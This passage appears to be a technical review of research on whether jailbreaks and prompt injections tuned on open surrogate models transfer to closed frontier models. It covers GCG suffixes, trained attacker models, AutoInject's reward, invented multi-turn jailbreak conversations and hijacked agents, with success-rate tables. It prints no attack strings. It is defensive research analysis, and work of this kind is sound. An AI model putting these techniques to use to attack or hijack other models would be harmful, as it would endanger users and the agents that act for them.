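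The loss signal accounted for only part of the improvement over the untuned injections. The team ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses, and it reached 43.8% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 61.3% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The search recorded the best version of each injection from 45 rounds, so trying many random variants was enough to raise the rate. Using the real losses added about 21 percentage points on each model.

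Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the settings the attack relied on. Customers could no longer request such slight training, and the service began to process at least four examples at a time, which made it impossible to match a loss to a single input. The team argues that such limits also hurt honest customers, who benefit from precise control over training. Google has since replaced all the Gemini models in the experiment with newer ones.

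### What carried over between Gemini models

Labunets and colleagues then tried the finished injections on other Gemini models and concluded that they transferred well. The table also gives the results for the untuned injections and for the search with random numbers. The last column shows the difference between the two searches, which is the best estimate of what the loss signal contributed.

| Tuned on → tested on (success rate in %, 2025) | Untuned | Random signal | Real signal | Difference (points) |
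|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro → 1.0 Pro | 42.5 | 61.3 | 82.0 | 20.7 |
| 1.0 Pro → 1.5 Flash | 29.5 | 45.0 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| 1.0 Pro → 1.5 Pro | 33.5 | 53.0 | 63.5 | 10.5 |
| 1.0 Pro → 2.0 Flash | 45.5 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 Flash → 1.5 Flash | 27.5 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 21.5 |
| 1.5 Flash → 1.0 Pro | 39.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 Flash → 1.5 Pro | 31.5 | 55.5 | 60.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 Flash → 2.0 Flash | 48.0 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 3.5 |

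Retention would be a misleading measure here. Injections tuned on 1.5 Flash worked more often on 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash, a retention of 136%. But injections from the random search did almost as well on 2.0 Flash, so most of that success did not depend on what the optimiser had learned about 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues suggest that 2.0 Flash may be better at following instructions, including injected ones.

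The real signal contributed about half as much or less on every other model. Some of the differences are within the noise, since the standard deviations for individual rates range from about two to seven points. The 0.5-point difference on 1.0 Pro, for example, grew to 7.5 points when the team removed randomness from the model's answers. The injections from 1.0 Pro kept a clearer advantage on 1.5 Pro, so some of the tuning carried over.

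The random search may have done so well partly because the team gave 15 of the 40 injections an extra phrase telling the model to follow a new instruction. Both searches started with this phrase, but the untuned injections did not include it. Those 15 are 37.5% of the set, so the phrase could in principle account for the entire rise on 2.0 Flash from 48.0% to 85.5%. Selection may also have contributed. The paper defines its main success rate as the best result for each injection over all rounds. If the transfer rates follow the same definition, they measure success for an attacker who can try many versions on the new target and keep the best.

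The Gemini results are weaker evidence for transfer between related models than the Llama result. The two Llama models were successive versions of the same size, whereas the Gemini source and target shared a developer and a name but often differed in both size and generation.

### How well open models predict closed ones

*Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) at Meta, measured how closely open and closed models agree on ordinary questions. It tested whether two models react in the same way to the same change in their input. An attack through a surrogate depends on this, though the paper contains no attacks. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text, and 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

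For each model $M$ and question $x$, the team calculated the log-odds of the two answers:

$$\ell_M(x) = \log P_M(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log P_M(\text{no} \mid x)$$

They then removed one sentence $i$ from the prompt, leaving $\tilde{x}_i$, and recorded how much the log-odds changed:

$$\Delta\ell_M(x,i) = \ell_M(x) - \ell_M(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The squared correlation $r^2$ between two models' values of $\ell$ measures how well one model's answers predict the other's. The same calculation for $\Delta\ell$, the change in $\ell$ when a sentence is removed, measures how similarly individual sentences influence the two models. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the median $r^2$ was 0.669 for $\ell$ but only 0.404 for $\Delta\ell$. Two models can therefore give similar answers even when different sentences influence them.

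The agreement was weaker still for single words. Across all pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.451 for removing a sentence and 0.168 for removing a word. Word-level agreement is probably more relevant to GCG, which builds an attack from many small changes to tokens. If $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the effects of a change on the surrogate and the target, measured in standard deviations from the average, the best linear prediction is

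$$\hat{z}_T = r\, z_S$$

An $r^2$ of 0.168 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, assuming it is positive. A change whose effect on the surrogate is three standard deviations above average would then have an expected effect on the target about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The drop could be larger in practice, because an optimiser selects changes that exploit the surrogate's peculiarities, and adversarial tokens are very different from the passages in this test.

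Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to guess which sentence in the passage had most influenced GPT-4o. Its guess was right 82% of the time for the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, but 47% of the time for the rest. This may be one reason readable attacks can transfer better than strings of odd tokens, since a clear statement is more likely to affect many models in the same way, but the experiment did not test that directly.

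Two models can also attend to the same words but respond to them differently. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, but they predicted almost nothing about the effect of removing a sentence. Yang and colleagues found that their successful suffixes shifted the defended model's attention from the user's request towards the injection. A suffix might shift another model's attention in the same way and still fail to change its answer.

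### Choosing a relative

Models from the same family did not always agree closely. Llama-3.3-70B's answers predicted GPT-4o's about as well as GPT-4.1's did ($r^2$ of 0.852 and 0.838, respectively). Qwen2.5-0.5B was a poor surrogate for every other model, including the larger Qwen models. The closest pair was Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, successive releases of the same size, with an $r^2$ of 0.956 for answers and 0.826 for the effects of removing a sentence. The Llama transfer test, in which the suffix kept most of its success rate, used a similar pair.

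Using an open model from the target's own developer as the surrogate, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma, can remove some of the obstacles to transfer. For example, Gemma 2 has the same tokeniser as the Gemini models of its time, and Labunets and colleagues used it to work out how to format conversations for Gemini. They also attacked Gemma 2 on their own machines to decide how many token replacements to try in each round.

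But a shared tokeniser does not mean two models have the same weaknesses. A direct test would be to tune injections on Gemma, replay them on a Gemini model of the same generation, and compare the results with those from an equally resistant open model made by another company. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggest that a common developer may help less than an attacker would hope. Chlenski and colleagues could not include GPT-5 or Claude in their comparison because neither provides the probabilities of its answers.

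Attackers could also use the most capable open model as their surrogate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, attackers can soon download a model as capable as a closed one still in wide use. This would help them if transfer failed mainly because surrogates were less capable than their targets.

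However, equally capable models can respond differently to an attack. Benchmarks mostly score whether a model gives the right answer, and capable models will agree on many answers because those answers are correct. Chlenski and colleagues found that much of the apparent similarity between models came from their knowing the right answer. The median $r^2$ for the models' answers fell from 0.718 to 0.498 when the analysis included only questions whose correct answer was yes, and to 0.407 when it included only those whose correct answer was no.

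Resistance to injections also depends on training that capability scores barely reflect. SecAlign changes how a model treats instructions in data, and a developer can add such training without improving the model's science or mathematics. This is consistent with the results of the Gray Swan competition, where capability was a weak predictor of vulnerability.

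## Attacks that did carry over to frontier models

Some optimised attacks have worked on frontier models they were not tuned on. In September 2026, *Climbing the Hill* reported that an attacker model trained against two GPT-5.6 models hijacked agents running on GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts in 47.3% of test cases. In *ContextualJailbreak*, jailbreaks tuned on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b worked on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 70% of the time.

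These results show that some optimised attacks transfer between models. They are much weaker evidence that attacks tuned on a small open model will transfer, because in both experiments a small model wrote the attacks but the search tested them on a larger or more robust one.

### A small attacker model is not a small surrogate

The attacker model writes the injections and the surrogate reads them. Either can be small, so the claim that "a small open model broke a frontier model" is ambiguous.

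Qwen3-4B was the surrogate in the AgentDojo experiment. In *Climbing the Hill*, a release of the same model instead wrote the injections used against OpenAI's models. How easily Qwen3-4B itself could be hijacked made no difference there, because it was not the target.

*ContextualJailbreak* comes close to a controlled comparison of the two jobs, because it always used Qwen3-8B as the attacker model but varied the surrogate. The table shows how often the finished jailbreaks worked on other open models, with success defined as a nearly complete harmful answer.

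| Surrogate (success rate in %, 2026) | On Qwen3-8B | On gpt-oss-20b | On Llama-3.1-70B | On gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Qwen3-8B wrote the jailbreaks that later worked on GPT-5, but it was nearly useless as a surrogate for attacking gpt-oss-120b. Llama-3.1-70B was hardly better despite its size. Gpt-oss-20b, which is much smaller but was harder to jailbreak, did best of the three. However, it belongs to the same family as gpt-oss-120b, so the table doesn't show how much of its success came from its robustness and how much from its family.

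A trained attacker model also writes a new injection for each case instead of reusing a finished one. In *Climbing the Hill*, it first reads the user's exact request, which a real attacker would rarely know. Training the attacker takes many queries to a model other than the eventual victim. If that model is proprietary, its provider could notice the queries, even though the victim's provider sees none of them.

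### AutoInject and its queries to the target

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, used an even smaller attacker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method, AutoInject, trains it to write a suffix that follows a plain statement of the attacker's goal. Nearly all early suffixes fail, and a bare record of failures gives the attacker model nothing to learn from. AutoInject therefore asks GPT-4o-mini to compare each new suffix $x$ with the best one so far, $x^{*}$, and adds the answer to the reward:

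$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, P(x \succ x^{*})$$

The score $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and $r^{\text{util}}$ records whether it also completed the user's task. The last term is GPT-4o-mini's estimate of the probability that the new suffix is the more effective of the two. Even when neither suffix works, this term can distinguish one that nearly succeeded from one that was far from succeeding.

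Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with six handwritten templates in AgentDojo. One template is the plain instruction that AutoInject builds on, so it serves as the untuned baseline.

| Target (ASR in %, 2026) | Plain instruction | Best template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 23.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.0 | 20.5 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6 | 1.6 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 1.2 | 5.7 | 12.6 |

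These rates measure direct attacks rather than transfer, because AutoInject could try up to 260 suffixes on the model listed in the table for each pair of user task and attacker goal. Over the 949 pairs in the full benchmark, that allows almost 250,000 runs of the agent per target. The results are best compared with those of TAP run directly on GPT-5, and they don't show how well GCG's strings from Qwen3-4B would have done with a better search.

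The large number of tries also makes the comparison with the templates uneven, since each template is a single fixed text. One sign of this is that agents on every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the user's task more often under attack than without it. The rate rose from 75.0% to 98.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward, which favours suffixes that leave the user's task intact. But picking the best of many runs could produce the same rise, because an agent that completes a task three times in four will almost always complete it in at least one of several runs.

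If the attack rates come from the same selected runs, they are closer to success within 260 attempts than to the success of a finished suffix sent once. A chance of one in 300 per attempt, equal for all cases, would be enough to reach 58%:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{300}\right)^{260} \approx 0.58$$

The team accessed Claude through a service that added one of Amazon's filters, so the 12.6% result reflects both the filter and the model.

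AutoInject also has an offline mode, in which the attacker tunes suffixes on substitute tasks and models and then sends them to a target without any feedback, which is transfer in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues report that many of their suffixes worked on other models and tasks, and suggest that production models share the weaknesses these suffixes exploit. This finding is evidence against a barrier to transfer, but the 58% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure most likely to be quoted, is not.

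Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with RL-Hammer, a 2025 method that trains an attacker model on one set of tasks and uses it on others. Because early successes are scarce, RL-Hammer trains against a weaker model alongside the real target. They call it a transfer-based attack, but the transfer they describe is from training tasks to new tasks, so a high success rate does not necessarily show that its injections transfer between models. They consider its access to the target's environment unrealistic for most attackers, and found AutoInject competitive with much less access and fewer queries.

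### Why training against GPT-5.6 produced nothing

RL-Hammer failed against newer models. *Climbing the Hill* tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in which agents shop, manage code on GitHub or handle everyday errands. Qwen3-4B was the attacker model, and the target was GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra. The success rate was 0% on both targets, even within ten attempts. PISmith, a more recent training method, also scored 0% when it trained Qwen3-4B directly against either model.

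Both methods had done well on an older benchmark, InjecAgent, where RL-Hammer reached an attack success rate of 86% against GPT-5-nano and PISmith reached 95%. The targets were not OpenAI's hardest. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna is the least robust and Sol is the most robust. Sol is also considerably more expensive to query than Terra, the third model.

The rarity of successful attempts explains the zeros. An attacker model of this kind learns by comparing attempts that worked with attempts that failed. If each attempt at a case succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1 - s)^{K}$. With ten attempts, this is about 9.6% if $s$ is 1%, about 1% if $s$ is 0.1%, and about 0.1% if $s$ is 0.01%. In the last case, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain only failures. Every attempt in such a batch gets the same score, so the model has no success to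 imitate, and the training budget can run out before one occurs.

Practice against an easier model can raise $s$, but only if the attacker model learns something that also works on the harder one. After practising on GPT-4o-mini and training further against Luna, the attacker model reached a 1.4% success rate within ten attempts on Luna. The rate was 87.5% when the same attacker model practised on GPT-5-nano instead, with the same training method and tasks.

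An example in *Climbing the Hill* may show what went wrong. In one GitHub case, the attacker model trained against GPT-4o-mini wrote an injection that openly cancelled the user's task, while the one trained against GPT-5-nano kept the task and presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of it. Hofer and colleagues noticed the same contrast between TAP's injections for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. The example suggests that training against GPT-4o-mini reinforced an approach that Luna resists, although a single case can't show how common the pattern was.

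GPT-5-nano was in turn too weak a target to prepare the attacker model for Terra. The model trained only against GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. This is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.17%, but at that rate only about one in 60 batches of ten attempts would contain a success. After further training against Terra, the model succeeded within ten attempts 1.6% of the time.

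Adding Luna to the preparation raised the starting success rate on Terra to 1.9% per attempt. If all cases had been equally easy, the attacker model would have succeeded on about 17% of them within ten attempts. It succeeded on 6.1%, so a few easy cases accounted for most of the successes. These were enough for the model to learn from, and after training on Terra itself, it reached 18.3% per attempt and 45.0% within ten.

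The initial 0% success rate understated Terra's vulnerability, since the same four-billion-parameter attacker model later broke it in nearly half the cases. The 1,800 failures still support the case against weak surrogates, because they came from a capable attacker trained only against a model that was easy to hijack and then used on one that wasn't.

### The trained attacker model on new targets

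*Climbing the Hill* trained its final attacker model against GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra, then froze it and tested it on seven models it had not trained against.

| Target outside the training (2026) | One attempt (%) | Within ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 49.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4 | 47.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 14.2 | 35.5 |
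| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9 | 7.3 |

The baselines show that practically all the success came from what the attacker model had learned against other models. On the first six models, Qwen3-4B without the training scored 0%, apart from 0.2% within ten attempts on Muse Spark 1.2. AgentDyn's standard handwritten injection scored 0% on all but the defended Qwen model, where it reached 3.6%.

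Whether a target shared a family with the training models explains little about how hard it was to attack. Sol belongs to the same GPT-5.6 range as two of the models used in training, yet it was the hardest target in the table. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 come from other developers and were easier. If transferring to a different family were the main obstacle, Sol should have been easier than both. Differences in robustness fit the results better, although the table doesn't show what makes Sol more robust.

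The attacker model wrote new injections for each case, so the experiment did not test whether one universal string would work everywhere. But in one sense the texts carried over along with the attacker's skill. The attacker received no feedback from GPT-6-Luna and was not told which model it was attacking, so it would have written the same kinds of text for Terra. A text saved from an attack on Terra, without checking whether it had worked there, should on average do about as well against GPT-6-Luna in the same case as one written during an attack on GPT-6-Luna.

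The 47.3% should still be discounted somewhat, because the attacker model had trained on the GitHub cases, which account for more than half of its successes. It succeeded against GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts in 80.0% of the GitHub cases, 47.0% of the everyday errands and 15.0% of the shopping cases. Without the GitHub cases, the rate drops to about 32% within ten attempts and 9% on a single attempt. GPT-6-Luna may also be easier to hijack than other GPT-6 models, because it shares its name with the least robust model of the GPT-5.6 range.

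On AgentDojo, which was not used in training, the final attacker model hijacked Terra within ten attempts in 29.9% of cases. The rate was 91.4% in the Slack setting but only 17.7% in the office workspace. Higher reasoning effort gave Terra little protection. On AgentDyn, the rate within ten attempts fell from 48.4% at low effort to 43.6% at high effort.

Extra training against one release also helped against the next. After more training against Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker model succeeded on it in 61.9% of single attempts. It then succeeded in 45.4% of attempts on Muse Spark 1.3, which it had never trained against and which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. Its success rate on 1.3 was therefore 73% of its rate on 1.2, compared with 47% for the version that had not trained on either Muse model. In the Llama experiment with Checkpoint-GCG, an attack on one release similarly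 kept most of its strength against the next. An attacker's work on breaking one version is therefore still useful when the developer releases its successor.

### From gpt-oss-120b to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude

The frontier test in *ContextualJailbreak* is closer to the original idea of transfer, because it replayed fixed texts. Each attack is an invented conversation that ends in a harmful request. The attacker submits the whole conversation in a single query, with each turn labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The search made up to 100 attempts at each of 50 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (a full refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). A score of 4 meant nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use after a little more research.

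The team took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b and sent them, unchanged, to five proprietary models.

| Target (40 attacks, May 2026) | Score of 4 or 5 (%) | Score of 5 (%) | Score of 0 (number of attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0 | 22.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 17.5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 25 |

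The abstract's 70% for GPT-5 uses a lower threshold than the attacks had to meet to enter the test. All 40 attacks had scored 5 on the surrogate, but only seven (17.5%) scored 5 on GPT-5. The 70% still matters for safety, because a nearly complete set of harmful instructions is a serious failure, but it exaggerates how much of the attacks' strength transferred.

The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the model the attacks had been tuned on. If it tends to overrate a certain kind of answer, the search will have favoured conversations that produce such answers, and the same error will affect the scores for GPT-5 and Gemini. The paper leaves checks by people and other judge models to future work. The number of attacks, 40, is also slightly puzzling, because the search stopped on a request once it reached a score of 5, and elsewhere the paper reports that this happened on only 36 or 37 requests.

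On the surrogate, gpt-oss-120b, the bare HarmBench requests never reached a score of 4, while the search reached it on 90% of them. Much of that gain came from wording. When the team sent only the last message of each conversation, which the search had also rewritten, 48% reached a score of 4. Sending the entire conversation as a single user message raised this to 72%, and sending it as separate turns raised it to 90%.

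The frontier results don't include rates for the bare requests, so it is harder to tell how much the search added there. The baseline may have been above zero, because some of the requests are for things like misinformation, which models refuse less consistently. On Qwen3-8B, almost a third of the bare requests reached a score of 4. GPT-5 refuses harmful requests much more consistently, so the baseline probably doesn't account for most of its 70%.

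The attacks did as well on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5, so the success on GPT-5 isn't explained by OpenAI having also made gpt-oss-120b either. They did far worse on the two Claude models. With only 40 attacks the rates are imprecise, but the 95% intervals for GPT-5 (about 55% to 82%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (about 9% to 32%) are far apart. Opus was no more resistant than the smaller Sonnet. The paper concludes that the developer's safety training matters more than model size. The results for these five models fit that conclusion, though filters outside the model could have the same effect.

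A readable attack tuned on a fairly robust open model can work on some frontier models most of the time. This suggests that prompt injections could transfer too, but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5 only had to produce text and the attacker controlled the entire conversation.

### JailBound and the missing baseline

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B. A version of the same model, fine-tuned on about 100,000 examples, first wrote the jailbreaks. An optimiser then adjusted the numerical vectors that represent some of the words and converted the result back into text. It ran two searches, one for attacks that stay strong when the vectors change slightly and one for attacks whose strength changes steeply. The published transfer rate for each target is the average of the rates from the two searches, based on 169 attacks per search.

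| Model (success rate in %, 2026) | Before optimisation | Stable search | Steep search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (surrogate) | 16.4 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.5 | 29.2 | 37.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 34.1 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1 | 35.7 | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 13.7 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 25.5 | 40.3 | 32.9 |
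| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 28.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 38.2 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

The success rates of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro would be strong evidence for transfer from a 14-billion-parameter model if the optimisation produced them, but Wu and colleagues report starting rates only for open models. On those models, the generated jailbreaks already worked on between 5.8% and 42.8% of attempts before any optimisation, depending on the model. The optimisation then roughly doubled the rate on Llama-3.1-8B but left it slightly lower on GLM-4-9B. The rates on the two frontier models could therefore come largely from the tuning or entirely from the original prompts.

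The standard for success was also looser than in *ContextualJailbreak*. Without seeing the request, a 14-billion-parameter classifier estimated the probability that the answer was unsafe, and 0.5 or higher counted as a success. An answer could pass without being useful or even relevant to the attacker's request. A different judge model gave similar success rates on the surrogate, but it also saw only the answers.

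The steep search transferred better than the stable search to every target the paper lists, even though the stable search was much better on the surrogate. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks from the steep search kept about half their success rate, while those from the stable search kept less than a quarter. If this result holds up, it would matter for the choice of attack. Wu and colleagues suggest that the strongest attacks may fit the surrogate too closely, as the 2023 suffixes seemed to do late in their search, but they did not test this.

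Other patterns in the data are hard to explain. Attacks tuned on Qwen2.5-14B worked on Qwen2.5-32B 56.5% of the time, while attacks tuned on Qwen2.5-32B itself worked only 20.1% of the time. On OpenChat-3.6-8B, transferred attacks worked 67.7% of the time and direct ones 24.6%. A transferred attack can occasionally beat a badly tuned direct one, but differences this large suggest that the direct searches failed or that the two tests were not comparable. When attacks were tuned directly on each of 37 open models, the two searches' success rates differed by exactly 14.4 percentage points on 21 of them, which is very unlikely if the measurements were separate. Until someone reproduces the experiment with starting rates for the proprietary models, it adds little to the case for small surrogates.

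## Laboratory tests of why attacks transfer or fail

Outsiders cannot see inside a proprietary model, so researchers studying why attacks transfer have worked mostly on open models, where they can measure activations, retrain the surrogate or change the attacker's objective. Their results suggest that transfer depends on how strong the attack is and how similarly the surrogate and the target respond to it. However, almost all of this work concerns jailbreaks, and the most detailed explanation, which is about refusal, does not apply to many injections.

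### The refusal direction

Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as a list of numbers, called activations, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research found a direction in this space that controls refusal in several open models. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this direction can be used to predict which GCG suffixes transfer.

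They calculated the refusal direction $v$ as the difference between a model's average activations for $n$ harmful prompts and $m$ harmless ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

The activations come from the end of the prompt, at the layer where the direction has most control over the model's behaviour. Let $a_i$ be the activations for harmful request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the activations for the same request with suffix $j$ attached. If $P$ projects a vector onto the refusal direction, the three properties that the team measured are:

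$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{refusal connectivity} &= a_i \cdot v \\
\text{suffix push} &= a_i \cdot v - a_{ij} \cdot v \\
\text{orthogonal shift} &= \big\lVert (a_{ij} - a_i) - P(a_{ij} - a_i) \big\rVert
\end{aligned}
$$

Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the bare request activates refusal. The suffix push is the distance the suffix moves the activations back along the refusal direction $v$, and the orthogonal shift is the distance it moves them at right angles to $v$. Suppose there are only two dimensions and $v$ is (1, 0). If a request sits at (5, 1) and a suffix moves it to (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

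Ball and colleagues used 100 harmful questions and four open models. For each question, they tuned 100 suffixes on each of the two smaller models and took one from a public archive for the two larger ones. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which combinations of question and suffix would produce a harmful answer. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when a property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

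| Suffixes tuned on → tested on (2025) | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B → same model | −1.43 | 2.46 | 0.17 |
| Vicuna-13B → same model | −1.37 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B → same model | −0.22 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → same model | −0.30 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-3B | −1.43 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B → Llama-3.2-1B | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.63 |

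The first four rows describe transfer between requests on one model, and the last two describe transfer between models. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, a push one standard deviation above average roughly tripled the odds of success, raising the predicted success rate from about 0.5% to 1.6%. In the opposite direction, the predicted rate for an average suffix was about 0.04%, and none of the coefficients in that row is statistically significant because there were too few successes. Llama-3.2 was the harder of the two models to jailbreak, so suffixes transferred better from the harder model to the easier one, as in the Gray Swan competition.

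The regression leaves much of the variation unexplained. Its pseudo-$R^2$, a rough measure of fit on a scale from 0 to 1, ranges from 0.07 on Vicuna to 0.28 on Qwen. On Vicuna, the push had almost no effect when the team tested it alone, and became important only when the regression included the other properties. Similarity in meaning between two questions also did little to predict whether a suffix tuned for one would work on the other.

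The team ran two interventions to test whether changing these properties changes the outcome. In the first, they reworded the questions and compared the change in refusal connectivity with the change in success. The correlation had the expected sign but was weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2. In the second, they rewarded GCG for producing a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift on Llama-3.2. With the best of six settings for each, rewarding the push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and rewarding the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. The strongest settings did worse than plain GCG.

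In both interventions, success was measured on the model used for tuning, so the results don't show that a larger push away from refusal helps a suffix transfer to a different model. IRIS provides better evidence for that, since its penalty on refusal-related activity raised a GCG suffix's success on GPT-4o from 2% to 22%. But the push explains only what a successful suffix does inside one model, not why the same text should produce that push in a second model.

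### Injections that trigger no refusal

A request to forward an email or add a calendar entry should have low refusal connectivity. If Ball and colleagues are right, injections that make such requests should therefore succeed easily. Yet GPT-5 did not follow most of the injections in the AgentDojo experiment, so refusal is unlikely to be the main reason they fail.

The Checkpoint-GCG experiment is a clearer case, in which the obstacle was the SecAlign defence rather than refusal. The defended Llama model ignored an injected instruction to print a particular word unless a strong suffix accompanied it, and no safety training teaches a model to refuse that request.

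A better counterpart to refusal would be the model's internal representation of who wrote a passage. Ye and colleagues' probes for role confusion measure something similar. To extend Ball and colleagues' method, one could average a model's activations for instructions from the user and subtract the average for the same instructions in tool output. One could then check whether successful injections move activations along the resulting direction. If an injection did this in the surrogate but not in the target, that would help explain why it failed to transfer.

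Refusal probably still matters for some injections. An agent may refuse to send passport details to a stranger or delete a company's files even when the user appears to ask for it. Attacks with such goals have to overcome both obstacles, and a suffix tuned on a surrogate that lacks one of them is not optimised to overcome it.

### The same function in different coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) examines why text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between language models, when earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that accept both images and text. The researchers explain the difference by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations.

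Consider a network that represents an input $x$ by two numbers and outputs the first. For some input, the numbers are (3, 1), so the output is 3. A second network stores the same pair rotated by a quarter turn, as (1, −3), and outputs the second number with its sign reversed, which is also 3. The two networks give the same answer to every input, so a change to the input affects both outputs equally. Suppose an attacker instead adds (2, 0) to each network's internal numbers. The first network's output rises to 5, but the second network's stays at 3 because it does not depend on the first number.

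In general, let the first network represent the input as $\phi(x)$ and multiply it by weights $w$. The second applies a rotation $Q^{-1}$ to the representation and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$
f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = f(x)
$$

Adding a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the vector of a given length that most damages the first output, the second change is on average only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large as the first, and half the time it goes in the opposite direction. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has a width of 3,072 dimensions, this ratio is about 1.4%.

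Gupta and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Pixel changes that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others, while changes to the internal layers mostly did not. Changes to the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks still differed little at that layer.

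For language models, they tuned soft prompts, sequences of numerical vectors that enter the model in place of words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model had almost no effect on others of the same width. But when the team fine-tuned one Llama model on three different datasets and saved 13 versions during training, soft prompts tuned on one version often worked just as well on another. The versions' activations pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

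A second similarity measure, which ignores rotation, exceeded 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Two companies' models can therefore arrange the same texts in nearly the same pattern but along different axes, roughly as in the two-network example. An important weakness of the soft-prompt results is that the attack's strength varied a lot between random seeds, even on the model it was tuned on.

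### Why suffixes still fail across families

An adversarial suffix is text, so it is an attack on the input. The two-network argument therefore allows it to transfer, but guarantees transfer only if the models respond identically to every input. Real models were far from identical in Gupta and colleagues' own GCG test. They tuned suffixes on pairs of image-and-text models, without using any images, and tried them on 14 others. A single suffix could have a success rate of 0% on one model and 100% on another. Models built on the same language model as the surrogates tended to be more vulnerable, whereas sharing an image encoder made little difference.

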